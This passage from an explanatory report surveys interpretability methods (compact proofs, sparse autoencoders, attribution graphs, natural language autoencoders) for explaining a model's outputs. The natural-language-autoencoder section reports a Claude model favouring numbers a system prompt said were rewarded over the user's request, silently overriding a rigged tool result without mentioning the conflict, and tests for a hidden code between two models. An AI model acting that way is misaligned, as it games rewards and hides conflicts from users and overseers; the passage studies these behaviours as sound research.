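The most obvious way to prove that figure is to run a model on every input and count the correct answers. This applies the trace approach to every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the model finds the largest number. It also takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion, for a very small model, and each additional number in the input multiplies that count by 64 or more.

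Gross and colleagues inspected the weights and found a simple procedure. The model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies whatever it attended to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They used part of this knowledge to shorten the proof, by showing that if a model of this design handles certain simplified inputs correctly, it must also handle the originals correctly. For the input 50, 12, 7, 31, the simplified versions include 50, 12, 12, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31. Many originals share the same simplified versions, so there are far fewer cases to check.

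Even shorter proofs rely on more of the interpretation. Some replace the model's attention calculation with an approximation in which only the size of each number matters. The proof must then assume that everything the approximation leaves out causes the largest error it could.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations (approx.) | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
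| Check simplified inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the interpretation more fully | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues found across 102 proof strategies that shorter proofs give looser bounds, so the accuracy they guarantee falls further below the true accuracy. The models were equally accurate throughout. The guarantee drops from 99.92% to 70.2% because the interpretation, though nearly right, leaves out small effects that the proof must allow for.

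Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee tended to be tighter when the explanation was more faithful, meaning that the model's attention really did depend almost entirely on the size of the numbers. The correlation was moderate, and Gross and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends the approach for grading an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. With this approach, a vague explanation gives a worthless guarantee, and an exhaustive list gives an extremely long proof.

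Gross and colleagues measured performance over all inputs, not why one input led to one output. They also used single-layer models without the feed-forward parts found in ordinary language models, and their proofs taught them nothing new about the models they studied. But their comparison helps state precisely what the trace lacks. Someone who understands something about a network can replace many separate runs with a short argument, whereas the trace only records the runs.

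### Whether a short explanation exists

All of this assumes that somebody could find a shorter account, which Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubted is always possible in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They observed that fewer than 100 lines of code, which researchers understand, can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, the same researchers have every weight and can inspect any activation, yet they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording argued that, so far at least, people have needed a compact description for any meaningful understanding.

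Some tasks have a short description. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for the board game Go, and books of advice have not come close. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that recognising objects and using language are more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any general principle. They gave the example that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has a red one. A network has to store such facts to use them, and a short description of the network would have to leave most of them out.

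They advised describing how a network learns instead, through its architecture, training goal and learning rule. This does little to explain a single output, though it may be good advice for a science of networks. The lender's network has the same architecture and learning rule whether it accepts or refuses an applicant, so these cannot explain why it accepts some and refuses others.

Explaining a single output may also take much less than describing the whole network. An answer about balloons presumably uses what the network stored about balloons but not most of the rest. Similarly, the loan officer's sentence about 2.75 covers one applicant, not the whole network. So even if a whole network has no short explanation, many of its outputs may have one. The hard cases would be outputs that result from thousands of small influences.

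Ayonrinde and Jaburi stated the assumption as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, given time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which networks use in their calculations but nobody could translate into terms people understand.

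They offer no argument that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define "most" and "of a suitable kind", so nobody can test it properly yet. The existing evidence comes from small cases, such as the short procedure for finding the largest of four numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and then, after a long delay, suddenly begins to handle new ones well. The model's internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as one would expect if it had replaced a long list with a rule. But people might still be unable to read the compressed form, just as they can't read the contents of a zip file.

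In their work on compact proofs, Gross and colleagues approximated several of a model's weight matrices separately. Their guarantee about the model's performance then had to allow for the worst possible combination of the small errors, which made it worthless. In the actual model, the errors stayed small. They speculate that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, people could measure parts of a network's reliability but not explain them.

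Even if the principle is true, it might allow explanations that are too long for some readers to use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights. A length equal to the square root of that number would qualify, but for 70 billion weights that is about 265,000 items. A team of auditors might work through that many, but CK could not.

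If the weak principle is false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say, interpretability researchers will face obstacles they cannot overcome and should consider working on something else. Someone who needs to explain an output would be less affected. A lender could still rerun the network and find that debts of 2.75 would have led to credit, because that method requires only the inputs to be meaningful, not the activations. Where no such test gives a usable answer, an honest explainer would have to admit that there is no faithful explanation. Since the Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse, a firm in that position might have to use a simpler model for the decision.

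### Checking explanations against the trace

The trace is excellent evidence because of the same qualities that make it a poor explanation for CK. Suppose the lender's letter states that the applicant's debts exceed her income by 20,000 euros. In the original network h1 is 1, which stands for 10,000 euros, so the letter is wrong. In the rescaled network h1 is 2, which still stands for 10,000 euros, but a careless checker would read it as 20,000 and approve the letter. Anyone who uses the trace as evidence therefore also needs the weights.

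Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. This is stricter than requiring it to predict the same outputs. Suppose someone explains the model for the largest of four numbers by saying that it sorts them and outputs the last one. This explanation predicts the model's output almost every time, so the outputs alone can't rule it out. The activations do rule it out, because sorting requires comparing the numbers with one another, while the model's attention scores rise with each number's own size, almost regardless of which number comes last in the input.

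An explanation's agreement with the recorded activations is weaker evidence for it than disagreement is against it. For example, Jonas and Kording's recordings fitted the idea that certain transistors dealt with the brightness of the screen, but the idea was wrong. To test an explanation that fits the record, an investigator has to change the relevant activation, rerun the network and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. An auditor who can ask for only one thing should therefore ask for a way to rerun the system on chosen inputs and alter its activations, rather than a file of activations from a single run.

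## Extracting features and the steps between them

An auditor who can rerun a model and alter its activations still has to decide which activations to look at. Several methods narrow the choice. The simplest methods score parts of the input, and the most ambitious are meant to recover the steps between input and output.

### Scores for the input and probes for information

Input attribution gives each part of the input a score for how far it raised or lowered the output. Setting an input to zero, as with the toy credit network, is one way to get such scores, but it takes a fresh run for every input tested. A cheaper way is to multiply each input by the slope of the output, meaning how fast the output changes as that input increases:

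attribution of input i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The two methods give different scores for the refused applicant.

| Input | Value | Slope | Value × slope | Effect measured by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 2.5 | +5 | +4.5 |
| Debts | 3 | −2 | −6 | −2 |
| Years at address | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The slope-based scores happen to add up to −0.5, which is her actual score. But they rank debts as the largest influence, while removal ranks income first. The slope describes only small changes. Once her debts fall to 2, h1 is zero, and cutting them further doesn't improve her score. A lender who quotes either figure should therefore tell her what it measures.

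In an image classifier, attribution gives each pixel a score, and the scores form a heatmap. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, point out that attribution shows where the important parts of an image are, but not which concepts the model used. A heatmap that covers a school bus could come from a classifier that responds to yellow paint or from one that responds to wheels.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from one layer's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether activations contained information about syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. The studies found many kinds of information, but Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

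A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use. Suppose the credit network had a third hidden unit, h3, that equaled the applicant's age and had an outgoing weight of 0. A probe would read her age from h3 perfectly, and an auditor might suspect age discrimination, but changing her age could not change the score.

A probe also detects only the properties somebody chose to test for. This hardly matters if an auditor already has a property in mind, and a probe may then be the best tool. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) cites negative results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when nobody knows which properties to test for.

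### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on a large collection of activations from the model under study. It learns a dictionary of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

x̂ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …

Each direction is a feature, and each u is the amount of that feature, which cannot be negative. In the basic version, training looks for the directions and amounts that minimise

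‖x − x̂‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. If λ is zero, the autoencoder can use thousands of features for every activation, too many for anyone to interpret. If λ is very high, it uses no features and can't rebuild the activation.

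In the earlier example of superposition, the direction (1, 0) stands for a city, (−0.5, 0.87) for a date and (−0.5, −0.87) for a programming language. A text that mentions a city and a date has the activation (0.5, 0.87). Suppose the autoencoder has learned the right directions and λ is 0.1.

| Amounts (city, date, language) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
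| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 2, 2, 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | (0.45, 0.78) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Amounts of 2, 2 and 1 rebuild the activation perfectly, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. But they include a programming language that the text never mentions, and only the penalty favours 1, 1 and 0 over them. The penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate the amounts present, because 0.9, 0.9 and 0 give the lowest total.

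A text that mentions all three has the activation (0, 0), and the simplest description of that activation uses no features. This description accurately reflects what the network has encoded, even though it is wrong about the text.

In practice, an autoencoder estimates the best amounts in one step with a trained layer, u = max(0, Wx + b), instead of searching for them each time. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use a variant that replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active at once.

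The objective rewards short descriptions, which may not match the concepts a person would choose. If the dictionary had room for a fourth direction at (0.5, 0.87), one unit of it would rebuild the activation with a total of 0.1, about half the total for "city" and "date". Training would then tend to produce a separate feature for texts that mention both. Researchers call this feature splitting. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Larger dictionaries seemed to make the features narrower still.

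### Naming the features

Training produces features without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages of text on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. They tested each label by having another language model use it to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a passage. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

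Those were neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues found that learned features did substantially better than neurons on automated measures of this kind. Feldhus and Kopf warn that language models tend to write labels that are too broad, and that changing the prompt can change the label for the same component. They add that a high score may reflect the guessing model's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the label.

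Researchers can rarely check a feature's label exactly, but in arithmetic they can test the feature on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues had used ordinary text examples to label one feature as responding to sums that end in 5. The full set of sums showed that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The text examples fitted both labels, but someone relying on the first would wrongly expect the feature to be active on 7 + 8. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such mistakes are much worse for features with less clearly defined subjects, such as the many that relate to refusing a request.

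*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of error. Labels are usually based on the words where a component is active and the tokens it immediately promotes, so they miss influences from further away. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. ADAG, an automated labelling system, therefore traces each neuron's activity back to all earlier tokens and forward to the possible outputs.

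On eight groups of neurons, ADAG's labels for what activates a group scored about as well as a human expert's (0.77 against 0.78). Its labels for a group's effect on the output scored higher than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison may favor ADAG, because ADAG kept the best of twenty attempts at each label and a language model did the scoring.

### Building an attribution graph

A list of well-named features doesn't show how one feature led to another. To trace that, researchers need a version of the model in which the features do some of the computing. Ameisen and colleagues build one with a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of a feed-forward part of the model from its input. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute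 to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The training objective again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. Replacing all the feed-forward parts with this transcoder gives a replacement model.

The researchers then run one prompt and record which features are active, typically around a hundred per token. The features never reconstruct the original activations perfectly, so the researchers add the difference at each point as an error node, which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention weightings at the original model's values for this prompt. The replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because the error nodes add what the features miss.

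The next step is to estimate effects. For a source feature s and a later feature t, the edge between them is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined weight of the direct paths from s to t. Because the attention weightings are fixed, the total input to each feature is simply the sum of its incoming edges. The same calculation works on the credit network. For the refused applicant, h1 receives +3 from debts and −2 from income, and sends −2 to the score. The other unit, h2, receives +2 from income, +1 from years and −2 from a constant, and sends +0.5. Anyone who draws those numbers as arrows has the network's attribution graph.

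A graph for a language model can have millions of edges even when the prompt is short, so the researchers prune it, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. They measure how much pruning loses with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the important influences that comes from the remaining features rather than from errors or deleted nodes. For a prompt about a made-up acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter setting left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

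Finally, a person groups the remaining features and names the groups. In the acronym prompt, three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. Only the fact that "Digital" starts with D mattered here, so the three became one group. Grouping requires judging what matters, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that did this well enough. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the technique to models that take images as well as text, still relies on human experts for the final diagram. ADAG automates the grouping by putting together neurons that respond to the same parts of the input and push the output in the same direction.

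### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have stored a direct association between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out the state first.

The attribution graph contained both a path from Dallas to Austin through Texas and direct connections from Dallas to Austin. On the path through Texas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues named "say a capital" because it promotes the names of capital cities. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" groups activated features that promote "Austin".

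This graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. One standard test is ablation, which switches a feature off by setting its activation to zero or an average value. Steering sets the activation to some other value. The researchers steered each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal activation, a stronger change than switching it off.

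Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran a prompt about Oakland to find the California features. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

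In these results, which features explain the model's answer depends on the alternative it is compared with. The Texas features explain why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", since replacing them produces "Sacramento". They do not explain why it named a city at all, and the "capital" features are a better explanation of that.

ADAG found a similar structure in Llama 3.1 8B without a person interpreting the graph. The unaltered model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the group for capital cities to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Setting the group for Dallas and Texas to zero lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. "Austin" still led, which suggests that other parts of the network also carried information about Texas, or that the model used the shortcut. Most of the other groups had little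 effect when switched off one at a time.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find the share hard to quantify. The cases they published are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Someone using this method to explain an arbitrary output would probably fail more often than not.

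Even a successful graph takes time to read. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though further tests take longer. That may be acceptable for a developer investigating a serious error, but it would not suit a company that owes explanations to thousands of customers it has refused.

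Part of the problem is reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, and it left 21.7% of the feed-forward output unexplained. For a smaller 18-layer model, the figure was 11.5%. These errors add up across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement for the smaller model without correcting the errors, its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so the two would probably agree more often on easy text.

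Fixing the attention weightings causes another kind of failure. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features active on the text of option B, but it could not show why the model attended to that option instead of 1776 or 1865, which is what someone asking about the answer would want to know.

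The graphs also normally show only active features, so they miss cases where the output depends on a feature staying inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

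Work from 2026 gives mixed evidence on how far these problems can be reduced. ADAG traces the model's own neurons, so it needs no transcoder and has no reconstruction error of this kind. Arora and colleagues cite their earlier finding that diagrams made of neurons can be about as small as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. This is hard to reconcile with Ameisen and colleagues' tests, in which neurons did much worse than learned features, although the two groups calculated the effects differently. ADAG's neurons may still have several meanings, so a label that fits questions about capitals may not fit anything else. ADAG also leaves out how the model's attention patterns were computed, and its tests on a few selected tasks produced no figure comparable to "about a quarter".

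*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports weaker results for diagrams small enough to read. It reviews work that builds diagrams from learned features and tests each one by setting everything outside the diagram to its average value. The small diagrams that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would mean that the diagram alone did as well as the full model. The steps in a low-scoring diagram may still be correct, but most of the model's performance depended on parts that nobody had explained.

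Another option is to build the sparse features into the model from the start. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues designed an image classifier whose output depends only on the rebuilt activations, and the contributions of its concepts add up exactly to the score for each class. In one photograph, the colour yellow accounted for 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The classifier's accuracy was competitive, but the approach can't explain a model already in use, and people still have to work out what each concept means.

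### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a complete and readable explanation may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to try every possibility. One of them computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to do this:

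- Check that A or B is 1, and that they are not both 1.
- Check whether A is 1 and B is 0, or B is 1 and A is 0.

Both procedures give the right output in all four cases, but their intermediate steps differ. The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute the function correctly on their own. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its units as logical steps consistent with the recorded activations. There were about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all, and most contradicted one another.

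They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each procedure predicted. Both procedures matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. That might be good news for explaining language models, which perform many tasks with the same weights. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

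Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why. They also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it.

That view is reasonable for some people. All 45,543 readings agree on the output for every input, so the choice of reading doesn't matter to a person who only needs to know what output different data would have produced. But a developer who plans to repair "the step that checks for both" has a problem, because that step exists in only some readings. The choice also matters to an auditor if one of the readings describes an unlawful intermediate step.

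### What a successful intervention leaves open

Interventions are the best evidence that a graph describes the original model, but how much they prove depends on how they are done. Ameisen and colleagues usually try an intervention over different ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect, which makes success more likely. Their method also holds the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer are guaranteed to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

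Most of these tests also check only the direction of an effect. Ameisen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, then suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The explanation correctly predicted that the last digit would change and the tens digit would not, but it did not reliably predict the new last digit.

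In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The two models diverged considerably in later layers, so a short chain like the one from Dallas to Texas is easier to trust than one with many steps.

Steering can succeed even with an activation the model never uses. Méloux and colleagues discuss a 2023 warning by Makelov and colleagues that interventions may activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the model's normal operation. Suppose the credit network had a fourth hidden unit, h4 = max(0, −income − 1), with an outgoing weight of −2. Forcing h4 to 1 would lower any applicant's score by 2, so an investigator might conclude that h4 helped cause the refusals. But incomes are never negative,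 so h4 is zero for every real applicant. The investigator could catch the mistake by checking how active h4 is on ordinary applications, or by setting it to zero and finding that no score changes.

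## Translating activations into sentences

Anyone who reads an attribution graph still has to name the features and work out what they do together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that turns an activation into English text in one step. It uses two language models. The verbalizer writes a short text about an activation, and the reconstructor produces an estimate of the activation from that text alone. If the estimate is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation, but the text may still be false.

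### Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor

The researchers choose a target model and one of its layers, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The activation they want to explain is the residual stream at one token position after that layer.

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe an activation. The researchers replace the placeholder's usual starting values with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, one token at a time, as it would for any other prompt.

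The reconstructor is a copy of the target model without the layers after the chosen one. It receives the verbalizer's text but not the original activation or the input that produced it. A small set of added weights converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

Plain copies do not work because the verbalizer has never received a mid-network activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarize the features a language model would most likely use at that point to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 was given only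 the texts, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain, and the researchers concede that this introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, the two models train together without any summaries:

1. The verbalizer writes texts about a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds each activation from its text, and training adjusts its weights to bring the result closer to the original.
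3. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of text that led to close reconstructions. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

### What the score rewards

Training minimises the average squared distance between each activation h and its reconstruction ĥ:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

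Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares L with the error from guessing the mean activation h̄ every time:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on the constant guess. The three directions from the example of superposition are enough for a small calculation. Suppose the verbalizer writes a sentence about each of three texts, and the reconstructor returns these estimates:

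| The text mentions | Activation | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| A date | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.16 |
| A programming language | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, −1) | 0.27 |

The average error is 0.28. The mean of the three activations is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 1 from it, so the FVE is 1 − 0.28/1 = 0.72. Real autoencoders typically score 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start. The ones Anthropic trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

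Neither formula refers to what the verbalizer's text means. The activation (1, 0) records that the input mentions a city, but not which one. If the reconstructor treats all city names alike, "this is about Paris" and "this is about Rome" produce the same error, even when the input is about Lima. The verbalizer's text doesn't have to be readable either. A verbalizer that wrote "blue" for cities and "green" for dates could get a perfect score once the reconstructor had learned the code.

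The warm start and the penalty for drifting from it keep the texts in English. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE increased.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* concludes that a good score shows only that a text identifies an activation. The paper gives the example of a two-part explanation, which says that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction. Steering could distinguish the two claims, because they imply different changes in the output.

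### A rhyme, a sum and a reply in Russian

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's larger models, and checked each of three findings by other means.

The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a second line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned rabbits several times, so the model seemed to have chosen its rhyme before starting the second line. To test this, the researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break.

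With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6, but it consistently changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

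A second experiment partly answers the objection that adding a "mouse" direction just makes the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model was planning anything. The researchers asked for an odd number, but the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. The edit contained no odd number, so making a word in the edit more likely can't explain the result.

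Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, that the model responded to the added direction much as it would respond to a prompt that said even numbers are penalised. On either reading the activation affects the choice, but the experiment doesn't show that the activation should be called a belief. The effect was also brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

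In the second case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and they outweighed the features for the tool's result when the model answered.

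Some of the explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. The attribution graph neither supports nor contradicts that conclusion. It helps a user understand why the model ignored the tool, but not whether the model meant to mislead them.

The Russian reply is the most persuasive case because it led to something outside the model that people could inspect. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five such conversations, each with a different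 reply language. In all five, the explanations named that language well before the reply began, and they seldom mentioned any other foreign language.

This suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreigner writing in English. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the responses untranslated. They searched for such examples and found them. That strongly supports the guess, though retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

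### Themes, names and details

In each of these cases, the researchers had to rely on recurring themes and ignore much of the rest, because the explanations contain made-up details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that an explanation in the couplet example quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. A fluent false statement like this is called a confabulation.

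Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations by having a language model extract claims from them and compare those claims with the input texts. Claims about the theme of a text were true 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that named a person or other entity and 24% for details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, an explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

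In a test on the last ten tokens of each text, a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations at earlier token positions. Reading the explanations at several neighbouring tokens before believing any of them therefore seems an easy precaution. Repetition doesn't prove a claim, though, because the same verbalizer generates all the explanations and could repeat a mistake.

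Another possible check is to delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, though it should have fallen if training penalised them more than true ones. The writing got steadily worse, as one might expect when the score does not reward good prose.

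The researchers also tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor used a code in which particular words had hidden meanings. If they did, rewriting the explanations should ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly. Shortening them to a few sentences lowered it much more, but that removes information whether or not there is a code. So the reconstructor seems to use the ordinary meaning of the text, even though much of the text is false.

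### Outside tests

Anthropic released its training code along with trained autoencoders for several open models, and the website Neuronpedia accepts new autoencoders from outside researchers. Most independent tests so far use Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, so their figures may not apply to Claude.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* changed the summaries used in the warm start. For one autoencoder, Claude wrote the usual guesses about each text. For another, it wrote false statements related to the text. After joint training, the first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. A separate Claude model judged 7.6% of the first verbalizer's claims about new texts to be true, and 0.7% of the second's. The first verbalizer's figure had been 21% after the warm start, so joint training made it less accurate.

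One likely reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on the last part of an explanation, which describes the final token. Even the false summaries usually quoted that token correctly. An autoencoder trained on only the last part of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67.

Joint training removes some kinds of false text. In another version of the experiment, every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer stopped writing this in fewer than 100 rounds, because the sentence was the same for every activation and took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

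Anthropic's verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 is far more accurate than these small ones, but its FVE is only 0.61. An autoencoder with a higher FVE therefore does not necessarily produce more accurate sentences.

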